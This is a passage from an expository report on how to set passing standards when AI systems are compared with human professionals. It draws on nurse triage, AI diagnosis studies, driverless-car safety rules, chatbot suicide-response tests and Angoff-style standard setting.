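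Some items can't be identical for the AI and the nurses. In the triage test plan, the service should hand 15% of calls to a nurse, such as a call from a child. A nurse who gets that call should deal with it herself. The nurses' results therefore provide a baseline for only the other 85%, and the judges need a fixed standard for handovers.

Developers don't yet report their own tests this thoroughly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and all three omitted a few.

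### Microsoft's AI against 21 doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, shows why such details matter. It reported that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed difficult cases with 80% accuracy, compared with 20% for experienced doctors. A version that combined several runs reached 85.5%.

The team took 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes them to teach doctors about puzzling illnesses. Each began with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and another language model revealed each finding only when asked for it. Like the use of actors in the triage test, this makes the test more realistic than one based on a written summary.

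Much of the human baseline meets the STREAM standard. Nori and colleagues report testing 21 doctors from the US and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors used the same interface as the AI. An automated judge graded the doctors' and the AI's diagnoses on the same scale. Doctors on the research team checked a sample from each and mostly agreed with the judge's grades.

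The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI's headline figures cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, because the AI did at least as well on those 56 as on the full set. Time may matter more. The doctors had no time limit for each case, but the team asked them to complete as many as they could. They averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes each, which is about seven hours of unusually hard diagnosis.

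The most serious problem is that the doctors couldn't use search engines, medical websites or AI. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But as a result, the 20% describes doctors working from memory, whereas doctors treating a patient with a baffling illness look things up and ask colleagues.

Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the cases cover so many fields, but they acknowledge that a generalist might refer the harder ones to specialists. MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors who debate the diagnosis, each with a different job, such as challenging the leading theory or keeping costs down. The study therefore compared a simulated team with individual doctors. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's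 whole team of generalists and specialists.

The gap is so wide that reference books alone might not close it. The best doctor got 41% right, and GPT-4o, an older model without the simulated panel, got 49.3%. The study is good evidence that the AI beats a lone generalist without references on rare and difficult cases, but it can't establish that the AI beats a hospital. It also can't establish that the AI would be safe with ordinary patients, because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so a system would not have lost marks for diagnosing rare diseases too often.

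A fairer repeat would use unpublished cases, so that the doctors could search freely without finding the answers. It would also include a second group of generalists who could consult specialists, and enough patients with nothing much wrong to count false alarms by both the doctors and the AI.

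## Choosing the level: novice, minimally competent or expert

The health-line nurses who provide the triage service's baseline vary in how well they perform, and the same nurse performs differently at the start and end of a night shift. Whoever sets the passing score therefore has to choose how good a nurse the service must match.

### Five levels on one health line

The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones for the same line. They assume 50 emergencies in every 1,000 calls.

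| Level | Who that is on the health line | Emergencies recognised | Emergencies missed per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entrant | A newly licensed nurse without telephone experience | 84% | 8 |
| Minimally competent | The weakest nurse the line trusts to take calls alone | 92% | 4 |
| Average | The average of all the line's nurses over all their shifts | 96% | 2 |
| Careful and competent | An ordinary good nurse who is rested and asks every question she should | 98% | 1 |
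| Expert | One of the few senior nurses whom the others ask for advice | 99% | 0.5 |

The argument for setting the passing score at a new entrant's level is that society already lets new entrants start work. But they start with an experienced colleague nearby, so the argument applies only to an AI whose decisions a nurse will check.

Licensing boards normally use the minimally competent practitioner, because any higher level would keep out people who can do the job safely.

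An AI that matches the average professional leaves clients as a group no worse off than they are now. The average is also the easiest level to measure, because calculating it requires only totals.

However, average performance includes people's bad days. Nurses miss some emergencies because they are exhausted or have three callers waiting, and nobody considers those misses acceptable. A careful and competent practitioner has ordinary skill but uses it every time. Software doesn't get tired, so it is hard to see why its passing score should allow for tiredness.

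The argument for the expert level is that a developer can copy expert-level software as often as it likes, whereas a health line can't staff every call with its best nurse. The expert level also suits work in which one mistake does permanent harm and nobody can catch it.

### Why licensing accepts the minimum

A nursing board can license a barely competent nurse because supervision, practice and the threat of discipline limit the harm she can do. The minimum is also tolerable because most people who pass a licensing examination score above it, so a patient who gets a nurse at random usually gets a better one than the board required.

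An AI that works alone from its first day lacks much of this protection. On the invented health line, the weakest nurse misses 4 emergencies per 1,000 calls, but the nurses as a group miss only 2. If an AI at the weakest nurse's level replaced them all, the line would miss twice as many emergencies, even though the standard for entry had stayed the same.

The AI would also repeat its mistakes. A nurse who never asks about blood thinners endangers her own callers, and a colleague may overhear and correct her, but an AI with the same gap endangers every caller who takes them, on every line that uses it. The AI may not improve with experience either. It may stay as it was on the day of the test, and if the developer updates it, it is no longer the version that passed.

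Discipline is the part of the licensing argument that applies best to AI. A regulator who finds a fault in an AI can stop every copy at once and repair them all with one correction, which no nursing board can do with a bad habit that thousands of nurses share. But someone still has to notice the fault, and a health line that has laid off its nurses can't easily switch the AI off.

Minimum competence is a reasonable level for an AI only if the AI is supervised as a new nurse is in the first months of work, for example by having a nurse approve each decision. Without that supervision, the people setting the standard should ask what minimum performance they would accept from someone who will never have a supervisor.

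### What an expert bar costs

Suppose the health line takes 100,000 calls a year within the service's scope, of which 5,000 are emergencies. The nurses catch 96% of the emergencies and miss 200, while a service that catches 98% would miss 100. If the passing score is set at the expert's 99%, the service fails, and for every year the developer spends improving it, the nurses miss 100 more emergencies than the service would have.

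Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes the same argument about cars. Its safety data page cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

This is a serious objection to an expert bar, but it assumes the AI really is better than what people have now. A lead of two percentage points in a test may disappear with real callers, who are more confused than actors. A somewhat higher bar leaves room for such a drop. The case for requiring expert-level performance is weaker, especially if the service can start small and the nurses keep their jobs in the meantime.

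### Which driver must a driverless car match?

Governments have had to answer this question for driverless cars, so driving is the best example of how the choice works out in law. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the British government, recounts how Britain got there. In January 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, reported on three possible standards:

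- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The government then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

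Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. They must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The wording allows either level. In June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed "equivalent" in a consultation that ran until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

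The department stresses that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or capable but careless. In public workshops, people liked the standard more once they understood this. Others thought it too low for a machine, and the department cites a survey suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

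Its main reply is that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked what distinguishes a driver who is better than careful and competent, many of the answers repeated earlier descriptions of a careful and competent driver. It also expects that a stricter rule than other countries have would delay the introduction of cars that might save lives.

The international rule uses almost the same words. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Its draft, which the Department for Transport quotes, requires safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver".

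People can agree on the phrase "careful and competent driver" and still disagree about how skilled that driver should be. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition for automated lane-keeping under which a careful and competent driver is good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Most people would call that driver an expert. Someone in the British workshops suggested the advanced driving test, which is also well above what a new driver needs.

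An older UN regulation, number 157 on automated lane-keeping, avoids the problem by describing a driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, this model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. Engineers can simulate the same cut-in with the model driver and the automated car, and expect the automated car to avoid any crash the model driver would avoid. This is much more precise than "careful and competent", but it covers only the situations somebody has modelled.

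In *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), Waymo set itself a more demanding model, a driver who is never drunk or sleepy and always has their eyes on the developing conflict. The company calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and acknowledges that no such person exists. The model's reaction time varies because it starts when events violate the driver's expectations, so the model reacts quickly to a car that brakes hard and more slowly to a danger that builds up gradually.

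Waymo then simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, with the NIEON model and Waymo's software each responding to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. This is the developer's own evidence, since Waymo built both the model and the simulation, but the model set a standard well above the average driver.

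| Reference driver | Drunk, tired or distracted driving | How to test an automated car against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Included | Compare crashes per mile |
| Careful and competent driver (Britain, UN) | Excluded | Judge the car's behaviour, with no agreed number |
| Model driver in UN Regulation 157 | Excluded | Simulate cut-ins and similar events |
| Waymo's NIEON driver | Excluded, and the driver never looks away | Simulate conflicts that other road users cause |

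The blog post *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022) points out that a model like NIEON also settles whether to compare the car with a tired teenager or a seasoned chauffeur. But the post says this comparison covers only half of safety. The other half is avoiding "stupid" mistakes that a human driver would be unlikely to make, which are rare in collections of human crashes. The post's example is a Waymo car confused by traffic cones.

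### A good average and a closed road

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected at the human rate. The rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury was 95% lower.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas, including drunk drivers. Waymo took the human figures from police reports and raised the injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. The adjustments are sensible but imperfect, partly because the human mileage data don't include the time of day, and people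 crash more often late at night.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The figures for single cities are uncertain because the driverless cars had only 64 of these crashes in total.

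The mileage came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate such rates for them. The abstract of *Rise of the machines* therefore limits its conclusions to the vehicles studied.

These figures compare Waymo with the average driver. Careful drivers would beat Waymo only if their rate of injury crashes were more than 82% below that average. That seems unlikely, because even careful drivers get hit by other people. Waymo can't compare itself with careful drivers directly, since nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

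On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides across the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had offered them.

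The restriction is consistent with the crash figures, which cover surface streets but not freeways. The figures also count only crashes, so they exclude a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone. A careful driver would still have stayed out, because a car driving through could hit a road worker.

Even if such mistakes did cause crashes, the average might barely change. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, over which average drivers would have 377 injury crashes. The fleet has 68, including 8 that happened because its cars drove into closed lanes. Its total is 82% below the human figure, and without those 8 crashes it would be 84% below. Someone who saw only the percentage would hardly notice a fault that puts road workers in hospital and that a learner driver would avoid.

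Waymo engineers Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that a single target for all scenarios isn't enough to demonstrate safety. They group scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and require the software to roughly match or outperform the NIEON model in each group.

The software doesn't have to beat the model of a human driver in every scenario, partly because the model has an unfair advantage. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and credits the model with whichever works best, while a real driver has to pick one. Testing by group of scenarios is a good compromise, but these tests cover sudden conflicts that somebody else starts. They don't cover hazards like a row of cones across a lane, so the software could pass every group and still drive through the cones.

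The British proposal would test for this kind of mistake directly. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected the idea because driverless cars have driven too little in Britain to prove such a figure, and collision statistics are available only after the cars are on the road. Instead, it drafted ten principles about behaviour. One requires vehicles to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and another to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. The two kinds of incident in California would have breached these two principles. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, had warned the department that overall comparisons with human drivers could hide important differences.

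An AI can be better than an expert on average and still be worse than a novice in one kind of situation, so the chosen level has to apply to each kind of situation that could cause serious harm, as well as to the total score.

### Chatbots among the counsellors

Driving has few well-defined groups between the average driver and the ideal one. Suicide prevention has many, because school staff, nurses, volunteers and psychiatrists all talk to people at risk, and researchers have given many of these groups the same test.

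The test, the revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, has 24 remarks from imaginary patients, each followed by two replies a helper might give. The test-taker rates each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total difference between these ratings and those of an expert panel, so a lower score is better.

In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave the test to three chatbots in the summer of 2024 and compared their scores with those of groups of people from earlier studies. The table shows some of these comparisons.

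| Who took the test | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US counsellors with a master's degree, after training in suicide intervention | 41.0 |
| US doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced volunteers at a Belgian suicide crisis line | 47.5 |
| US school staff, after training | 49.9 |
| US school staff, before training | 52.9 |
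| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US counsellors with a master's degree, before training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

McBain and colleagues compare Gemini with untrained school staff, but its performance was even closer to that of counsellors with a master's degree who had not yet had the training. Both descriptions are accurate, but "as good as a counsellor" sounds like a reason to use the chatbot, while "as good as an untrained teacher" sounds like a warning. Job titles are a poor guide to the level here, since the Italian psychiatrists did worse than American school staff, perhaps because of the translation or because treatment customs differ.

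The expert level is also difficult because an expert score on this test means agreement with one group of specialists in the 1990s. Neimeyer and Bonnelle, who developed the inventory, recruited the panel themselves for a study published in 1997 and used its ratings as the answer key. McBain and colleagues don't know how many years the panel's members had practised. Nobody can score below 12.9, probably because the key uses averages while test takers must give whole numbers.

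Claude did better than every group of people the study listed, but its ratings still differed from the panel's by an average of 0.76 points per reply, when the best possible figure is 0.27. All three chatbots also rated the replies too favourably, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. This is more dangerous than rating them too harshly, because it means accepting replies that the experts thought might do harm. A chatbot can beat trained counsellors on the total score and still have this bias, so a board that wanted a safe adviser would have to test for it separately. The test measures only whether a chatbot can judge a reply, which is easier than writing one to a person in distress.

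Later models have had to write the replies. *Introducing CARE* presents a benchmark from Rosebud, which sells a journaling app. The benchmark has five scenarios, each with a single message from the user, and it scores 50 replies from each model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had no critical failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had two, Claude Sonnet 5 had three, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer and generally more capable model than Sol, had nine. Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same total score, 7.4 and 7.3 out of 8, so the totals alone would not have shown that GPT-5.2 had four critical failures and Grok 4.7 had none. With so few scenarios, the ranking could easily change.

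### When reaching the expert level is bad news

A high score on a test of dangerous capability is a reason to restrict a model. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. In a licensing test, that result would support letting the model advise laboratories, but someone who wants to cause an epidemic could ask for the same advice. An expert-level passing score, which protects the public in licensing, would delay restrictions here, even though a model well below that level could already be useful to a novice.

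### The level for the triage service

The triage service replaces a nurse on every call it decides, and no nurse approves its decisions before callers receive them. It should therefore perform as well as a careful, competent nurse who has the usual software and a doctor to consult. The average nurse's performance is too low a standard because it includes emergencies missed through exhaustion. Requiring expert performance would exclude a service that misses half as many emergencies as the line does now.

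The service must reach this level separately on plain emergencies and on hidden ones, so that success with crushing chest pain can't make up for failure with head injuries. The judges who set the passing score also need a description of the weakest nurse who is still careful and competent enough to take calls alone. She asks every caller with a head injury about blood thinners, even at the end of a shift, but she might miss a heart attack whose only symptom is tiredness. For this service, the judges picture her instead of the minimally competent beginner a nursing board would picture.

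## Setting a passing score by expert judgement of test items

Once the judges agree on the weakest nurse they would accept, they have to turn that standard into a passing score. They usually do this by estimating how she would do on each test question. Testing specialists call this the Angoff method, after William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service, who described it in 1971 and credited the idea to his colleague Ledyard Tucker.

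The method works best on questions that have a right answer. Suppose the health line has a written test of 100 multiple-choice questions about triage, and only nurses and AI systems that pass go on to the test calls with actors. Five judges have to set the passing score for the written test.

### The Angoff method step by step

The judges need to know people near the borderline. *Standard Setting* (Qian, 2021) describes how NCSBN chose a panel for the REx-PN, a licensing examination for practical nurses in British Columbia and Ontario. NCSBN wanted at least nine judges and had twelve. At least one had to teach nursing, and at least one had to be a new nurse with less than a year of clinical experience. The health line's panel has only five judges, to keep the arithmetic short: two nurses who have answered the line for years, one in her first year there, the nurse who trains new staff, and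 an emergency doctor. Nobody from the AI's developer is on the panel.

Next, the judges agree on a description of the person they will picture. Qian asks them to imagine 20 graduates standing in order of ability and to draw a line where they would start hiring. The minimally competent candidate is the one standing on the line. The REx-PN judges named this candidate Patty and spent five hours asking how she would do at each activity of the job. The health line's judges picture the weakest nurse who is still careful and competent.

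The judges then practise estimating. For each question, they imagine 100 people like Patty and estimate how many *would* answer correctly. They are not asked how many *should*, because nearly everyone thinks a nurse should get every question right. In the first round, Qian doesn't give the judges the correct answers, since a question looks easier to someone who already knows the answer. If a question has four options, about 25 of the 100 would get it right by guessing, so the estimate shouldn't be lower than that.

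Qian also tells judges that estimates of 90 or 95 are unlikely, because Patty isn't that competent. That may be fair for much of a nursing examination, but it is bad advice for a question about crushing chest pain, which even the weakest acceptable triage nurse should almost never get wrong. If judges never give estimates above 90, the passing score can't exceed 90%, however dangerous the mistakes are.

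After the first round, the judges compare estimates and explain them. They may also see how real candidates did on each question. Then they estimate again. This second round is one of the usual changes to Angoff's original procedure, and boards call the result a modified Angoff method.

One question on the health line's test concerns a 68-year-old woman with diabetes who has felt exhausted since the morning but has no pain. The right answer is to ask about other signs of a heart attack, such as breathlessness. Judge E's first estimate is 95, because every nurse learns that diabetics can have painless heart attacks. Judge A, who trains new staff and has heard several of them ask such callers how they slept instead, estimates 50. The judges then learn that 66% of the working nurses who tried the question got it right.

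| Judge | First estimate for this question | Second estimate | Total for all 100 questions, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 64 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| D | 85 | 65 | 72 |
| E | 95 | 70 | 76 |
| Average | 72 | 63 | 70 |

The judges' second estimates for this question average 63 out of 100, so it adds 0.63 of a mark to the passing score. Each judge's total is the sum of their estimated chances over all the questions. Judge A's total is 64, which is the number of questions Judge A expects the borderline nurse to get right. The five totals average 70, which becomes the panel's recommended passing score and matches the familiar 70% only by coincidence.

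A different panel would probably have reached a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from panel to panel. The five totals differ from 70 by −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6. The squares of these differences add up to 80, and dividing by 4 (one fewer than the number of judges) gives 20. The standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Dividing that by the square root of 5, the number of judges, gives a standard error of 2.

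The average from a panel of five judges drawn from the same pool would therefore typically differ from the pool's average by about 2 marks. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 64 to 76. Nine judges who disagreed as much would have a standard error of 1.5 marks, and reducing it to 1 would take 20 judges. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because judges who have spent two days persuading one another are no longer independent.

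### The Bookmark method

Estimating 100 separate chances is slow. The Bookmark method, which testing specialists developed in the 1990s, replaces most of the estimates with one decision. The organisers first give the questions to real candidates, then arrange the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through the booklet and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below a fixed level, usually two in three. The organisers then use a statistical model to calculate the ability at which a candidate has exactly that chance on the marked question. After rounds of discussion like those in the Angoff method, the median of the judges' results usually becomes the recommended passing score.

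The judges no longer have to decide whether to give a question 60 or 65, but they still have to imagine a chance of two in three, a level set by convention. If the organisers chose one in two instead, careful judges would move their bookmarks to harder questions and reach the same passing score, while judges who left their bookmarks in place would set a lower one.

### The NCLEX passing standard

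NCSBN uses a modified Angoff method for the NCLEX. *Re-Evaluating the NCLEX-RN Passing Standard* (O'Neill, Marks and Reynolds, 2005) describes the September 2003 panel of nine registered nurses, one of them newly licensed. The nurses practised on 30 questions, then rated 300 in sets of 25, discussing each set before moving on. As they worked, they could compare their estimates with statistical predictions for candidates near the existing passing standard. This comparison helps judges who no longer have a clear idea of what beginners know, but it probably also moves the new standard closer to the old one.

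The redesigned NCLEX gives partial credit on many questions, so the probability of a correct answer no longer fully describes how a borderline candidate would score on them. According to NCSBN's *In Focus 2023, Vol. 1* (2023), the 2022 panels used two extensions of the Angoff method. In the option Angoff, judges consider each possible answer separately, and in the extended Angoff they estimate how many points the borderline candidate would earn.

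The panels also used the Beuk compromise to check whether the result was realistic. Judges estimate how competent new nurses are as a group, as well as what score to require. These two judgements often conflict. A panel might want a score that 30% of candidates would miss but believe that only 10% are incompetent. The procedure finds a score between the two positions, closer to the one on which the judges agree more.

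NCSBN can't state the NCLEX standard as a percentage, because the computer gives each candidate different questions. It uses logits, short for log-odds units, a scale that measures the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

chance = e^(ability − difficulty) ÷ (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.718. A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% on a question one logit easier and 27% on a question one logit harder. To convert the judges' average total into logits, NCSBN finds the ability at which a candidate's chances of getting each rated question right add up to that total. For example, if every question on the health line's test had a difficulty of 0, the passing score of 70 would correspond to an ability of 0.85,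 the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 30.

The passing standard for registered nurses is 0.00 logits. The zero point is arbitrary, so a standard of 0.00 doesn't mean zero ability or the ability of an average candidate. NCSBN raised the standard in five steps, from −0.42 before April 1998 to 0.00 in April 2013. A nurse who only just met the pre-1998 standard had a 40% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, compared with 50% for one who only just meets the current standard.

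The panel recommends a passing score, but NCSBN's board of directors makes the decision, every three years or when the test plan changes. Besides the panel's result, the board considers the history of the standard and of pass rates, and an annual survey of employers and nurse educators. NCSBN's *Passing Standard* also lists the academic readiness of high school graduates who want to become nurses. This is an odd factor for a criterion-referenced test, because weaker high school graduates may explain a fall in the pass rate but don't change the skill a patient needs from a nurse.

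Tillman dates the registered nurses' panel for the 2026 standard to July 2025 and the practical nurses' panel to September 2025, with the board to decide in December. NCSBN's *In Focus 2026, Vol. 1* (2026) reports that the board left both standards unchanged. It doesn't include the panels' recommendations, whereas in 2022 NCSBN said that the panels' findings supported keeping the standards. The standards in force since April 1, 2026 are 0.00 logits for registered nurses and −0.18 for practical nurses. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two examinations have different questions and separate scales.

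The passing standard for registered nurses stayed the same even though the pass rate for first-time, US-educated candidates fell from 91.2% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025, according to NCSBN (2026).

### Can judges estimate these chances?

The best-known criticism of the method concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of American schoolchildren for which judges had used a version of it to set achievement levels. *Setting Performance Standards for Student Achievement* (Shepard, Glaser and colleagues, 1993), a review by a panel of the US National Academy of Education, concluded that the method was fundamentally flawed. The panel thought it was nearly impossible to estimate a borderline pupil's chance on each question, and cited as evidence that the judges' standards shifted with the kind of question. Judges with a clear picture of the borderline pupil should arrive at much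 the same level of ability whether they are rating easy questions or hard ones.

A committee of the National Research Council repeated the criticism in 1999. Hambleton and ten other testing specialists replied the following year, defending the Angoff method as widely used and well researched. They considered the committee's account of it one-sided.

Wide use is weak evidence that judges' estimates are accurate, because a board rarely finds out whether its passing score was right. A better defence of licensing panels is that their task is easier than the one the academy reviewed. The education judges had to picture pupils at three different levels, whereas a licensing panel has to picture only borderline candidates, and its members may have trained such people.

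Impara and Plake tested something close to that defence in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998). They asked 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on a science test that the district had written. The teachers predicted the results of the whole class better than those of the borderline pupils, but weren't very accurate about either. They had the advantage of knowing their pupils, which most panels lack when they predict how Patty would do.

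Discussion doesn't seem to make judges' estimates more accurate. In a 2009 study of the method, Clauser, Harik and colleagues found that discussion brought the estimates closer to one another but no closer to candidates' actual results. A panel's standard error therefore measures agreement among the judges, and it can be small even when their passing score is wrong.

Item data help, but judges may follow them too readily. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and colleagues (2009) gave judges for a medical licensing examination accurate data on some questions and false data on others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in response to both. If they had been relying mainly on their own idea of the borderline doctor, they should have been suspicious of the false data.

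O'Neill and colleagues argue that no passing standard can be empirically correct, because how much ability counts as competence is a matter of judgement. Qian likewise tells nurses that there is no true value to find. Both are right about the choice of who counts as competent. But once the panel has defined a minimally competent candidate, the proportion of such candidates who would answer a question correctly is a matter of fact, and the panel's estimate of it can be wrong.

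Some of these errors cancel out. Judges commonly underestimate how well people do on easy questions and overestimate how well they do on hard ones. If a panel estimates 80 for an easy question when the true figure is 90, and 50 for a hard one when the true figure is 40, the total for the pair is still correct. The criticism therefore matters less for the total on a balanced test than for the estimates for single questions. A board that uses the method should show its judges data from real practitioners and check whether easy and hard questions lead to the same standard. It should also treat the result as a range within which someone has to choose the passing score.

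### An AI with the same total and different gaps

Even if the experts' estimates were perfect, they would describe a human test-taker. A nurse who can recognise an unusual heart attack can almost certainly recognise an ordinary one, and she can tell when she is talking to a child. Her score on a written test is therefore evidence of how she would answer many questions that weren't on it.

The logit scale explicitly makes the same assumption. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it requires the order of question difficulty to be the same for every candidate. An AI may not follow that order, and the uneven results that Li and colleagues found in general practice are an early sign of this.

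In the invented results below, a nurse and an AI both score 74 on the health line's written test, where the panel set a passing score of 70. The third column shows how those 70 marks are divided among the kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Questions | Judges' estimate for the borderline nurse | Nurse | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency with plain signs | 15 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Hidden emergency | 25 | 13 | 15 | 21 |
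| Same-day appointment | 25 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Self-care | 20 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Caller is a child, is pregnant or is calling for someone else | 15 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 74 | 74 |

The AI does much better than the nurse on the hardest questions, the hidden emergencies. But it fails to refer eight of the 15 callers it should have passed to a nurse, and its total score doesn't show this because it gains extra marks elsewhere. The service gets about 40 such calls for every 1,000 within its scope. At the same rate, the AI would fail to refer about 21 of them, while a person with the nurse's score would miss about three.

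The estimates also lose part of their meaning when one system replaces many people. An estimate of 63 means that 37 of 100 borderline nurses would miss the question about the exhausted woman. But if an AI misses it, every copy may miss it, and the same error could affect every similar call.

A Bookmark panel would have even more trouble with this AI, because a single bookmark assumes that a candidate who can answer the questions around it can also answer most of the easier ones before it. Adaptive tests have a related weakness. The NCLEX picks questions that it estimates the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting right, and it stops once the result is clear enough. An AI that answers hard questions well would get more of them and might never see the easy ones it fails. An AI should therefore take a fixed test that includes questions nearly every nurse would get right.

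Testing programmes that use logits can already spot candidates whose answers don't fit the expected order. In a person, this may suggest cheating or a gap in training, which the board can investigate. For an AI, it is a reason not to rely on the total score until someone has checked the results for each kind of question.

### Minimum scores and critical errors

The most direct fix is to require a minimum score for each serious hazard as well as for the whole test. This would take the panel little extra work, because its estimates can be added up for one kind of question as easily as for all of them. The AI above would then fail because of its seven out of 15, whatever it scored elsewhere.

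But setting every minimum at exactly the borderline nurse's expected score would be a mistake. She would sometimes fall a mark short through bad luck, and with five minimums she has five chances to do so. If the questions of each kind are equally hard and her answers are independent, she would meet all five minimums only about one time in ten, whereas she would pass on the total alone slightly more than half the time.

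A lower minimum can still detect a large gap. Suppose the panel requires 12 out of 15 on the questions about children and other callers whom the service should hand over. The borderline nurse, who averages 14, would reach 12 on more than 98% of attempts, while an AI that averages seven would do so on fewer than 1%. Smaller gaps are harder to detect with only 15 questions, so the most dangerous hazards need either more questions or a higher minimum, which would cause more needless failures.

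Separate minimums also make the judges' errors matter again, because errors on easy and hard questions no longer cancel out when nearly all the questions of one kind are easy. If judges underestimate how well nurses do on easy questions, they will set the minimum too low for questions that nurses rarely get wrong. For these questions, the panel should rely less on its estimates and more on the results of working triage nurses who have taken the same test.

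The other fix is a list of critical errors. Judges could start from the questions with the highest estimates. If all five think that at least 98 of 100 borderline nurses would get a question right, and a wrong answer could kill someone, then that wrong answer probably belongs on the list. An example is telling a caller with crushing chest pain to stay at home. To draw up the list, judges have to consider what a practitioner *should* never do. They were trained to avoid that question when making their estimates, so they should draw up the list in a separate session after the estimates are final.

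The borderline nurse is still a better reference for the judges than a minimally competent AI, because she represents the care that callers would otherwise get. Nobody has trained a hundred AI systems for the job or watched them improve at it, and a description based on this year's systems could be out of date before the test begins. The Beuk compromise doesn't carry over to AI systems, since there may be only one candidate and no pass rate to discuss. The panel could instead check how many of the line's own nurses would fail. If a third of those trusted nurses scored below 70, the judges would have reason to doubt either the passing score or the test.

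A language model could also act as a judge and produce thousands of estimates at little cost. Its estimates would need the same check as a human judge's, a comparison with how borderline nurses did. An additional weakness is that a judge similar to the candidate model may misread the same questions. If it misses the clue that a caller is a child, its estimate will be for a different problem from the one the nurses saw.

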